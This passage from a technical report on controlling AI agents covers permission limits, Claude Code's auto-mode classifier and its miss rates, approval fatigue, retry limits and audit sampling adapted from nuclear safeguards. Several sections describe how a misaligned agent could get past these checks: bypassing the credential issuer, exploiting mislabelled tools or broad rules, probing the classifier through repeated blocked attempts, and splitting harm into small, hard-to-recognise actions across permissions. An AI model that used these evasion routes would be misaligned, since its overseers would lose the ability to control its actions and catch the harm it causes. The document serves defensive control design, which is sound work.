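Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. In the email example, a delivery to the wrong person is in the set on the left but not the one on the right.

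| Where the limit applies | What the mechanism can check | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (Progent) | The tool's name and arguments | Correct rules, and tools that do only what the call describes |
| Resources (AC4A) | The resources and actions a call needs | An accurate translation by the application |
| Information flow (SEAgent) | The path that led to a call | Correct labels and trusted tools |
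| Process sandbox | The resources a running program uses | Sound isolation, with no helper outside it |
| Network allowlist | The destination of a connection | Listed sites that the agent can't use to leak data |
| Credentials that only narrow | The restrictions in the credential | A service that checks all of them |

A read-only token is a good starting point for the assistant that summarises issues in D, because GitHub enforces the read-only limit however the request is made. The token still allows reading every public repository, so a rule on tool calls can restrict the assistant to D. The assistant could bypass that rule if it obtained the token and contacted GitHub without using the tool, which a sandbox can prevent.

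### Which rules a mechanism can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only observes a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems work this way. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

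Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are policies stating that some definite bad thing never happens. Such a policy has to meet three conditions:

- Each run of the program either satisfies the policy or breaks it, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

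Meeting these conditions is not always enough, since the mechanism must also be able to prevent the violation. For example, it can't enforce a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it can't stop time from passing.

Access control is a safety property, because the bad thing is a forbidden operation. Rules that depend on earlier events can also be safety properties, and Basin et al. (2012) give history-based access control as an example. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The mechanism needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send anything. Parkinson and colleagues' lasting properties can work similarly, with a switch for each property that, once on, stays on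 until the session ends. Schneider's rule also allows the order that Meta describes, in which an agent communicates externally before it reads private data but never afterwards.

A ban on information flow is not a safety property, because no single run can show whether a secret influenced a message. That depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different. A mechanism can instead enforce a stricter rule that prevents the flow but also blocks some harmless behaviour. The Rule of Two is one such rule, since it can stop an agent that has read private code from publishing text unrelated to the code. Mechanisms that can insert or suppress individual actions can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class, but they still can't compare a run with others that didn't happen.

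Schneider also showed that when several of these mechanisms run together, a program has to satisfy all of their policies, which is the intersection rule again. A designer can therefore write many small rules and enforce each one wherever the necessary information is available.

### What no permission rule can decide

In the build repair described earlier, a rule can restrict the change to certain files and require a pull request, but it can't detect a deliberate flaw in the new code, which might do harm only when the code runs on an unusual input.

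Analysing code before it runs can reveal more than watching it run, because the analysis can cover runs that haven't happened yet. Schneider describes programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they obey a stated policy. Checking the proof can expose a deliberate flaw only if someone has stated precisely what would count as one, and few projects have a complete description of what their code should do.

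Permission rules have the same difficulty with other kinds of work. Sharma and Grossman note that AC4A can keep an agent's actions within its permissions but can't ensure that they are correct. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into favouring one of several valid products. Progent also doesn't cover the text that an agent writes for its user, so the assistant could leave a serious bug report out of its summary without breaking any permission rule.

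Permitted data can also reveal more than the owner intended. In one of Sharma and Grossman's examples, an agent has permission to read this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event is labeled "weekly", the agent can work out part of next week's calendar.

### How limits fail

Parkinson and colleagues' guarantees hold only if everything the agent can do goes through the component that issues credentials. They consider this their most demanding assumption, because a token kept by a tool server, or a confused deputy, can let the agent bypass that component. Schneider makes a similar point about the rule against sending messages, which works only if its definition of sending covers every way to send. Some of these may be hard to find. To look for a bypass, a designer can compare the resource's log with the issuer's record of the permissions it granted. A logged operation with no matching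 permission suggests that the agent has another route.

A mislabelled tool can defeat a ceiling without anyone bypassing it. If someone labels a tool as having no external channel when it has one, the ceiling will allow the combination it should forbid. A label can also become wrong later. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same.

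Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose labels for a tool, which ordinary software would then check against the tool's declared scopes. If the source code is available, program analysis could also show whether the tool can use the network or write data. Once the agent is running, network traffic from a tool labelled as local is a sign that the label is wrong. In the meantime, a network allowlist gives some protection because it blocks connections to unlisted sites whatever the tool's label.

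A rule can also be so broad that it permits arbitrary code. An agent with permission to run any Python script can do anything that its account, credentials and surrounding sandbox allow, and the inventory should record such a rule as granting all of that access. Users of coding agents such as Claude Code can write rules this broad. A designer can find them by looking for wildcards where the tool expects a program or a command.

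Automatic approval can have a similar effect. AC4A has an optional mode in which a language model works out which permissions a blocked call needed and grants them immediately, so the agent can try again. Sharma and Grossman say this provides no security beyond a log of what happened, and recommend it only for experiments or where auditing is enough. If any system's log shows that nearly every refusal led to a new grant, the limits are probably no longer restricting the agent much.

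Finally, the agent must not be able to tamper with the enforcement mechanism. Schneider requires that the program be unable to alter the rules or the mechanism's record of its current state. This protection depends on the software and machines it runs on. OpenAI reported an incident in July 2026 in which flaws in the supporting infrastructure caused the isolation around its models to fail. The inventory should therefore include the software that runs the sandbox and any service that connects the sandbox to other systems, even if the agent has no official permission to change them.

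## Deciding which actions a monitor must judge

Permission limits block some of an agent's requests without anyone having to judge them. In the GitHub example, a request to delete a repository fails because it exceeds the permission ceiling. For each kind of action that the limits allow, the designer must choose whether to let it run unchecked or have a trusted monitor judge it first.

Whether to block an action, let it run unchecked or send it to the monitor depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and on whether a rule can tell good uses from bad ones. The designer can block an action if misuse would be very harmful and the task doesn't need it. The designer can let an action run unchecked if misuse would do little harm, or if somebody can reverse the effects before they matter. The monitor judges actions that the task needs and that could do serious harm, depending on details no rule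 covers.

When the assistant repairs the failing build in repository A, for example, the system can refuse all access to the 48 private repositories. It can let the assistant read A's code and edit a separate copy, since nobody else uses that copy. Pushing the repair to GitHub affects other people, and only the content of the push distinguishes a repair from sabotage, so the monitor should judge the push.

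### How auto mode sorts an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that divides actions in this way. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block each action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes two groups of actions that skip the classifier. The first includes the use of tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, and whatever the user's own rules allow. The second is edits inside the project folder, which people can review and reverse with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including web requests, shell commands, and edits outside the project.

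Neither exemption is safe in every setting. The contents of a file that the agent only reads could still leak later. Claude Code now asks the user the first time the agent's file tools read something outside the project folder, and the user can block all such reads from then on. Exempting edits is safe only if nothing acts on the edited file before somebody reviews it. Anthropic therefore keeps a list of protected files and sends any edit of these files to the classifier, even when a user's rule would allow it. A designer's list should also include any file that a running service or an automated job reads.

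A user's own rules can also let too much through, as with the rule described earlier that permits any Python script. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. 5% had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete.

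Narrow rules, such as one that allows a particular test command, stay in force. These rules can still allow a destructive option that the user didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every rule allowing shell commands and sends nearly all such commands to the classifier. The setting slows the agent, but it suits a model that the organisation doesn't trust.

Auto mode can refuse an action through a deny rule or a hard denial, but only the deny rule is a fixed limit. An administrator writes the deny rule, and ordinary software applies it before the classifier receives the action. A hard denial is an instruction to the classifier. The built-in one forbids sending code or secrets outside the organisation, and no exception or user request can lift it. The classifier still has to recognise an action as a leak, so it can miss some.

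Deny rules are more predictable, but they match the text of a command and can miss the same operation written another way. The strongest block is enforced by the resource itself, for example when GitHub rejects a push because the agent's credential doesn't permit it.

A specific request from the user can override a less serious prohibition, such as the one on force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. The classifier should block a force-push after a request to "clean up the repo", but allow it if the user asked to force-push that particular branch. Users can also add prohibitions in conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to push. The classifier checks the conversation for such instructions each time, but the software may drop them when it condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any prohibition that must be guaranteed.

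The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps out most planted instructions. The classifier performed worse on overeager actions when Anthropic added the explanations and tool results. Without them, though, it sometimes lacks a relevant fact, such as whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

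Software outside the model can supply some of these facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. This works well with an untrusted model because the information doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second examines only the actions the first would block, and reasons about each before deciding. Because the second stage can release actions but never block new ones, it lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

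In March 2026 Anthropic reported tests on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Where the actions came from | Rate measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls | Employees' real use of Claude Code | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
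| 1,000 attempted data leaks | Synthetic examples, many with disguised commands | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. That is a reasonable trade for everyday programming, where the first stage's 8.5% false alarm rate would mean about 850 needless blocks in 10,000 calls. An organisation with its own monitor could let the cautious first stage decide alone on a few especially dangerous operations, where extra false alarms would matter less.

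The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed 9, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. That interval doesn't account for how Anthropic found the cases. Somebody had noticed every one of these actions, and the classifier may do worse on harmful actions that nobody notices. Anthropic has since changed the default classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the current rates may differ.

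In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to force-push, or treat one earlier approval as permission for something similar. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A fixed rule avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on consent. If a project never needs force-pushes, the server can refuse them all, so the classifier doesn't have to decide whether the user agreed to one.

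Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and misalignment. It tuned the classifier mainly for the first two, because its internal testing had produced examples of them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the classifier would catch a misaligned model that deliberately chooses harmful actions that look ordinary.

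OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in which a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in tests reported by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They warn against relying on it to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

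The classifier can miss fewer attacks when it has more context. After a red-teaming exercise by the AI safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the projects it protects, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of those attacks, so the classifier is less likely to have merely learned the examples.

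### How often people are wrong

The usual alternative to a classifier is to ask a person to approve each action. People who receive many requests may stop reading them carefully, which is called approval fatigue. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier came from Claude Code's users, and by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they paid more attention to whole plans than to single commands.

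Anthropic's August article also reports a more direct test of this. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

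Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

In the experiment, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, and adding a tired reviewer would have helped very little.

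Anthropic, the developer of auto mode, commissioned this study. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose from a mistake than in ordinary work. They might have been more careful with a company's production systems. All the commands were clearly dangerous, which may have favoured the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

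Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have used auto mode for different work.

Independent studies also find signs of approval fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

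Agents' requests for approval are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and linked 80 of them to users who had switched on automatic approval and 31 to requests that didn't make the consequences clear. A request to run a setup script, for example, shows the script's name but not what it will do.

Repeated approvals are a poor basis for new permissions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that permission systems should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. If a system turned repeated approvals into a standing rule, a few careless clicks could give the agent a lasting permission.

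*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show that a person may catch more dangerous actions when they receive fewer requests, because unnecessary requests can use up the attention needed for important ones. The simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly and then became less reliable with each further one. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue and used a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, so the exact figures mean little outside the simulation.

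### What fixed rules take away from the monitor

Fixed rules can spare a monitor or a person from reviewing most actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 (about 93%) stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. A reviewing agent received the other 720 and refused 7. The reviewer had no chance to stop a harmful action among the 9,280, so the safety of this arrangement depends on what Codex can do inside the sandbox. By default, it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access.

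A simple calculation shows how the two effects of fixed rules compare. Suppose an untrusted model attempts many harmful actions. The rules refuse a share *r* of them and allow a share *a* unchecked, and the monitor judges the rest with a miss rate of *m*. The share that gets through is

*a* + (1 − *r* − *a*)*m*

If the monitor judged everything, the share would be *m*. The rules therefore reduce the number of harmful actions that succeed only if

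*a*(1 − *m*) < *rm*

If the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions, adding the rules helps only when *a* is less than about a fifth of *r*. Suppose the rules refuse 20% of the harmful actions and allow 2% unchecked. About 15% then get through, slightly less than the 17% with the monitor alone. If the rules allow 10% unchecked, about 22% get through, which is worse than using the monitor alone.

The calculation assumes that the monitor's miss rate stays the same, but this depends on which actions the rules remove. Suppose a monitor sees 100 harmful actions, always catches the 40 most blatant and misses 17 of the other 60. A rule that refuses the 40 blatant actions raises the monitor's miss rate from 17% to 28%, but the same 17 harmful actions still get through. To stop more harm than the monitor already does, a rule has to refuse some actions that the monitor would miss. The rule against blatant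 actions may still be worth having, because it would hold if the monitor failed or somebody replaced it with a worse one.

The severity of those actions also matters. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A fixed permission limit can make a disaster impossible, whereas a monitor only makes it less likely. A designer might therefore accept a few more minor failures, and a higher total, in exchange for a limit that prevents the worst one.

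Designers should give the actions that run unchecked as much attention as those that the rules refuse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate when they tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because auto mode never judged some of the harmful actions. Each exemption should therefore have a stated reason, for example that the action affects only a disposable copy, and the designer should withdraw the exemption if that reason stops being true. People can also review a sample of the exempt actions afterwards, within the audit budget.

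When a monitor receives too many routine requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow changes to the sandbox, such as adding one folder that the agent regularly uses or allowing one specific test command, rather than exempting whole categories of requests. A broad exemption would save more reviews, but it would remove most of the boundary that the monitor is meant to protect.

### Resampling within fixed limits

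When a monitor blocks an action, the system can end the session, ask a person, or ask the model for a different action. Ending the session every time would waste a lot of useful work, because most blocked actions may be harmless. If 10 actions in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with auto mode's error rates would block about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones. Claude Code and Codex therefore usually tell the agent why they blocked the action and let it try something else. In OpenAI's internal use of Codex, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the blocked actions.

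This is a form of resampling, and it is safe only if a proposed action has no effect until the system has chosen it. Waiting for approval before running a command ensures this, but the command's text may not reveal what it would do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. Each project has its own file defining what the command does, so a command that deletes only those build files in one project can also delete the source code in another.

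The Caper system runs an agent's command on a trial basis. It first saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the command there and withholds the output from the agent. A separate model receives a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to contact another computer. If that model approves, Caper keeps the result and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and explains the refusal.

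Caper disables outside network access in the workspace to make these trials safe, because restoring a snapshot can't undo a leak. Without this fixed limit, even a proposal that the system later rejected could do permanent harm.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file, and on 102 harmless counterparts with the same request and command. The report of effects reduced the share of harmless tasks that the approving model blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 17.6% to 7.8%. They didn't test tools that adapt their behaviour to the trial, so these results may be too optimistic for an untrusted model that helped write the tool.

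Fixed limits also narrow the alternatives a model can propose. Suppose the monitor refuses to let the assistant open a pull request on D. If the assistant holds a broad token, it could then propose a comment, a new public repository or a change to some other project, and the monitor would have to judge each one correctly. If the token covered only A, none of those proposals could succeed. The monitor could then concentrate on judging different versions of the repair, some of which might still be harmful.

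The number of attempts needs a limit too, because each new proposal gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that every proposal is harmful and that the monitor misses each with probability *m*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

For three attempts and a miss rate of 17%, this is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The chance rises quickly with more attempts:

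| Harmful attempts | Miss rate of 5.7% | Miss rate of 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 17% |
| 3 | 16% | 43% |
| 10 | 44% | 84% |
| 20 | 69% | 98% |

Repeated attempts also increase the uncertainty. If the true miss rate is between 9% and 30%, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is between about 25% and 66%.

Retries add much less risk if only a tenth of the model's proposals are harmful. The chance that a harmful one runs is then 1.7% if the session ends at the first block and 1.9% if the model gets three attempts. A designer who doesn't trust the model can't assume that harmful proposals are this rare, and should set the limit for a model that keeps proposing harmful actions.

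The 43% figure depends on the monitor's mistakes being independent, which is doubtful because the same classifier judges every attempt using the same user messages. If a vague message leads it to assume consent once, it may do so every time. In the extreme case, the classifier would always be wrong in 17% of sessions and never in the rest, so three attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. If each attempt has a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three does is between 17% and 51%, however closely the mistakes are related.

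The chance could be higher than 51% if later attempts are harder to judge than the first. Each refusal gives the agent some information about what the classifier blocks, and a model with harmful aims could use that information to choose its next proposal. In most sessions, Claude Code now gives the agent only the name of the rule it broke, which reveals less than a full explanation but also gives an honest agent less help in finding a safe alternative.

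Both companies limit repeated attempts. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. Auto mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and then goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Both systems need the second limit because an agent can have many refusals without ever having 3 in a row.

These limits are less strict than they may seem. When auto mode pauses, the user decides and may approve almost everything, although a rare request might get more attention than the fiftieth in a row. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action but lets the agent keep working, so the limit no longer restricts the number of attempts. An organisation running an untrusted model unattended should add its own limit that ends the run and withdraws the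 agent's credentials until somebody has examined the blocked actions.

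## Matching the limits to the audit budget

Some harmful actions will get past both the permission limits and the monitor. Auditors can look for them afterwards, but only within the audit budget. How effective auditing can be on a given budget depends on how much harm a single action can do, which the permission limits can control.

Suppose a company's customer-service agent issues 1,000 refunds a month, and the company wants a 95% chance of noticing if the agent improperly gives away $10,000. If one refund can be that large, auditors have to check nearly all of them. If the agent can't refund more than $100 at a time, the same loss takes at least 100 improper refunds, and a small random sample will probably include one.

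### How many actions to audit

Let *M* be the amount of harm the organisation wants to catch, and *x* the most harm that one action can do. To do that much harm, the model must take at least *d* = *M*/*x* harmful actions, rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose auditors examine *n* of the *N* actions, chosen at random, and recognise every harmful action they examine. Any particular harmful action escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *d* escape is about

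(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*

This slightly overstates the chance, because auditors don't examine the same action twice. If the organisation accepts a chance *b* of missing everything, the number of audits it needs is

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

If auditors recognise only a share *q* of the harmful actions they examine, each harmful action escapes with probability 1 − *qn*/*N*, so the required number of audits is the previous one divided by *q*. For 1,000 refunds and a 5% chance of missing everything, the numbers are:

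| Largest refund allowed | Improper refunds needed to lose $10,000 | Audits if auditors recognise all of them | Audits if auditors recognise 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 | 950 | Not possible |
| $5,000 | 2 | 777 | 971 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 259 | 324 |
| $100 | 100 | 30 | 37 |

In the top row, auditors who recognise 80% of improper refunds can't reach 95% on any budget, because they would miss a single improper refund one time in five even if they examined all 1,000.

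In practice the audit budget is often set first, and the designer has to choose a limit that fits it. If the company can afford 50 audits a month, it must take at least 59 improper refunds to cause the loss, so the cap should be about $170. If auditors recognise only 80% of the improper refunds they audit, the cap should be about $135.

The formula sets the share of actions to audit, so an agent that takes twice as many actions needs twice as many audits. The designer can therefore reduce the number of audits by limiting the number of actions as well as their size.

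### A method from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives this formula in its glossary of nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material from peaceful use. There, *M* is usually a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. *N* is the number of containers in a store, and *x* is the average amount of material in each.

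An IAEA manual (1982) gives the example of a store of 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. Taking 1,500 kg would mean emptying 75 of them, so inspectors need to check 470 containers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was emptied. The manual's formula for this number approximates the exact calculation for sampling without repeats. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the formula overstates the sample size by at most three containers in the cases that matter for safeguards.

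*Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) develops a more general theory of such inspections, using statistics and game theory. Its chapter on yes-or-no checks assumes that an inspector who looks can always tell whether the records match the facts, so there are no false alarms. That assumption is better suited to checking whether a container is empty than to judging whether suspicious code is harmful. Auditors of an AI agent will spend part of their budget investigating actions that turn out to be harmless.

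Another difference is that a container's size limits how much uranium anyone can take from it, whereas an agent's action has no natural size, so a permission limit has to bound it. Many organisations may not have such a limit. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which only a quarter named explicit definitions of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls.

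The bound should also be a maximum, even though the IAEA uses an average. Containers in one group usually hold similar amounts, though *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when they don't. An agent's actions can differ greatly, and a model with harmful aims could choose the worst ones. If the average refund is $40 but the limit is $5,000, the designer should use $5,000.

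### When the sample is less reliable than it looks

The formula assumes that harms add up. This is roughly true of refunds, but ten leaked files may do far more than ten times the harm of one if together they reveal how to break into a system. A single leak could also expose everything else. In the GitHub example, if one private repository held the company's keys, the designer should treat reading it as the whole of the possible harm, not a fiftieth, and set *d* to 1.

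The auditors must also count actions correctly. If a script can issue 100 refunds and the log records them as one action, a $100 cap on each refund still allows a $10,000 loss from a single logged action. The designer can limit the total effect of each logged action, or have the payment system log every refund separately.

Auditors can't sample an action that isn't in the log. In Zorz's survey, 84% of respondents claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A log that covers 90% of actions could still miss all the harm, since a model could do all of it through the unlogged 10%.

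Auditors must select actions at random, in a way the model cannot predict. If they always examine the largest refunds, the model can avoid audits by keeping to smaller ones. If they examine only what the monitor has flagged, they will never discover what it misses. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) therefore proposes hidden random reviews of unflagged outputs. Auditors can select each action independently with a fixed probability as it occurs, so they do not need to know in advance how many there will be.

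Recognition is the hardest part to estimate, because it can depend on how the model spreads the harm. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) multiply the chance of selecting a tampered container by the chance of recognizing the tampering. Inspectors report a container only if its measured content falls short by more than three times the instrument's typical error, so with a typical error of 15%, a container would have to appear to be missing more than 45% of its material. Someone could take a little from each of many containers, so the researchers repeat the calculation for different numbers of containers and use the number that gives the lowest chance of detection.

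The same could happen with refunds. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the company pays for 324 audits, expecting ten improper refunds, each of which its auditors would recognise 80% of the time if they examined it. The model could instead make 40 improper refunds of $250, with excuses so plausible that auditors recognise only 10% of those they examine. The chance of missing all 40 would be about 27%, well above the intended 5%. Splitting the harm into more actions makes detection more likely only if each action doesn't become much harder to recognise.

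Auditors can partly make up for this by looking at the sample as a whole. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* studies inspections that check each container and also test the combined discrepancy across all measured containers, because the combined test is better at detecting many small thefts. Similarly, 13 slightly generous refunds might each look reasonable but form a pattern if they all went to new accounts. Organisations can also combine quick checks on many actions with thorough ones on a few. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* does this with measuring instruments of different accuracy.

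Neither remedy helps if there is a kind of harmful action that auditors never recognise. Auditors who recognise 80% of harmful actions might always spot four kinds of fraud and never the fifth. A model that used only the fifth kind would go undetected however many actions they examined.

### When an audit comes too late

The calculation so far gives the chance of discovering the harm, but the discovery may come too late to prevent it. Suppose the cap is $1,000, auditors recognise every improper refund, and the company stops the agent as soon as they find one. Finding the tenth improper refund would reveal the $10,000 loss but not prevent it. Auditors must catch one of the first nine to prevent the full loss, so the company needs 284 audits, up from 259.

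Audit delays greatly increase the number of audits needed. If four more improper refunds go through while auditors are examining one, only auditing one of the first five can reveal the problem in time, and the company needs 451 audits. If nine more go through, no audit budget can prevent the loss, and the designer has to speed up the audits or slow down the agent.

Nuclear inspectors plan around a similar deadline. The IAEA estimates how long it would take to turn each material into weapon parts, and uses this to decide how quickly inspectors must detect a theft. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, taking a significant quantity all at once, from protracted diversion, taking small amounts over a longer period. Random audits are much better suited to detecting protracted diversion.

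*Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring* (Jarman and Smith, 2016) compares periodic inspections with continuously running instruments by calculating the chance that each will have detected a loss by a given time. A designer can judge audits of an agent in the same way, by how likely they are to find the problem while someone can still act on it.

An audit after the fact cannot undo some actions, such as publishing a private repository. One bad software release might also run on thousands of machines within minutes. The designer should forbid such actions or require a check before they take effect. The same applies to any series of actions that the agent can finish before the first audit result arrives, and to any action whose harm auditors are unlikely to recognise.

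Delaying an action can sometimes give auditors time to stop it. The IAEA describes a system that compares a nuclear plant's declarations with data from its own equipment and notifies the operator when an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut, may go ahead. Similarly, a company could hold refunds for two days. Auditors who found an improper refund in that time could cancel it and any others still waiting.

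### Dividing the audits among permissions

Most agents have several permissions, and their possible harms differ. Suppose the agent's 1,000 actions in a month are 900 refunds of up to $100, 90 account credits of up to $1,000, and 10 supplier payments of up to $10,000. If auditors treated them as one group, they would have to assume that any action could lose $10,000, and would need 950 audits. Applying the formula to each group separately gives far fewer:

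| Permission | Actions | Most one action can cost | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 900 | $100 | 27 |
| Account credits | 90 | $1,000 | 24 |
| Supplier payments | 10 | $10,000 | 10 |

The total is 61. Because a single supplier payment could cause the whole loss, a person should approve all ten before the money is sent, and auditors can concentrate on the rest.

The model might try to avoid detection by dividing the harm between groups. For example, it could make 50 improper refunds and 5 improper credits, with each group causing $5,000 in losses. Auditors would have about a 22% chance of missing all the improper refunds and a 21% chance of missing all the improper credits, but only a 4.6% chance of missing all 55.

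The IAEA's 1982 manual proves that the chance of missing every part of a theft of *M* is *b*, however the theft is divided among the groups. If someone takes a share *s* of *M* from one group, the chance of missing that part is *b*^*s*. The shares add up to 1, so multiplying the chances gives *b*. In the manual's example, 994 checks cover 67,730 items in seven groups, and the chance of missing every part of the theft is between 4.3% and 4.9% for each of three ways of dividing it.

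The proof assumes perfect recognition. Bevill and colleagues show that dividing a theft can help the thief when smaller thefts are harder to identify. In their example of a uranium enrichment plant, based on invented but realistic figures, the thief does best by taking about a fifth of the target from one group and the rest from another, which carries only an 11.2% chance of detection. A designer who suspects that auditors will overlook small harms should therefore test strategies that combine permissions as well as those that use only one.

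### When the model anticipates the auditor

A model may be able to work out how its auditors choose what to examine. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem using the example of a hospital checking whether employees have improperly opened patients' records. The auditor first commits to a probability of examining each target. The employee learns these probabilities, but not the random choices, and picks the most rewarding violation. A policy designed this way doesn't depend on keeping the probabilities secret.

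In the best policy, the auditor never checks some actions and sets the probabilities of checking the others so that they are equally attractive to the violator. Suppose an auditor can check one of three actions, and misusing them would gain the violator 10, 5 or 1 if unchecked and nothing if checked. If the auditor always checked the first action, the violator could misuse the second and gain 5. If the auditor instead checks the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, misusing either gains 3.3 on average. The third isn't worth checking, because misusing it gains only 1.

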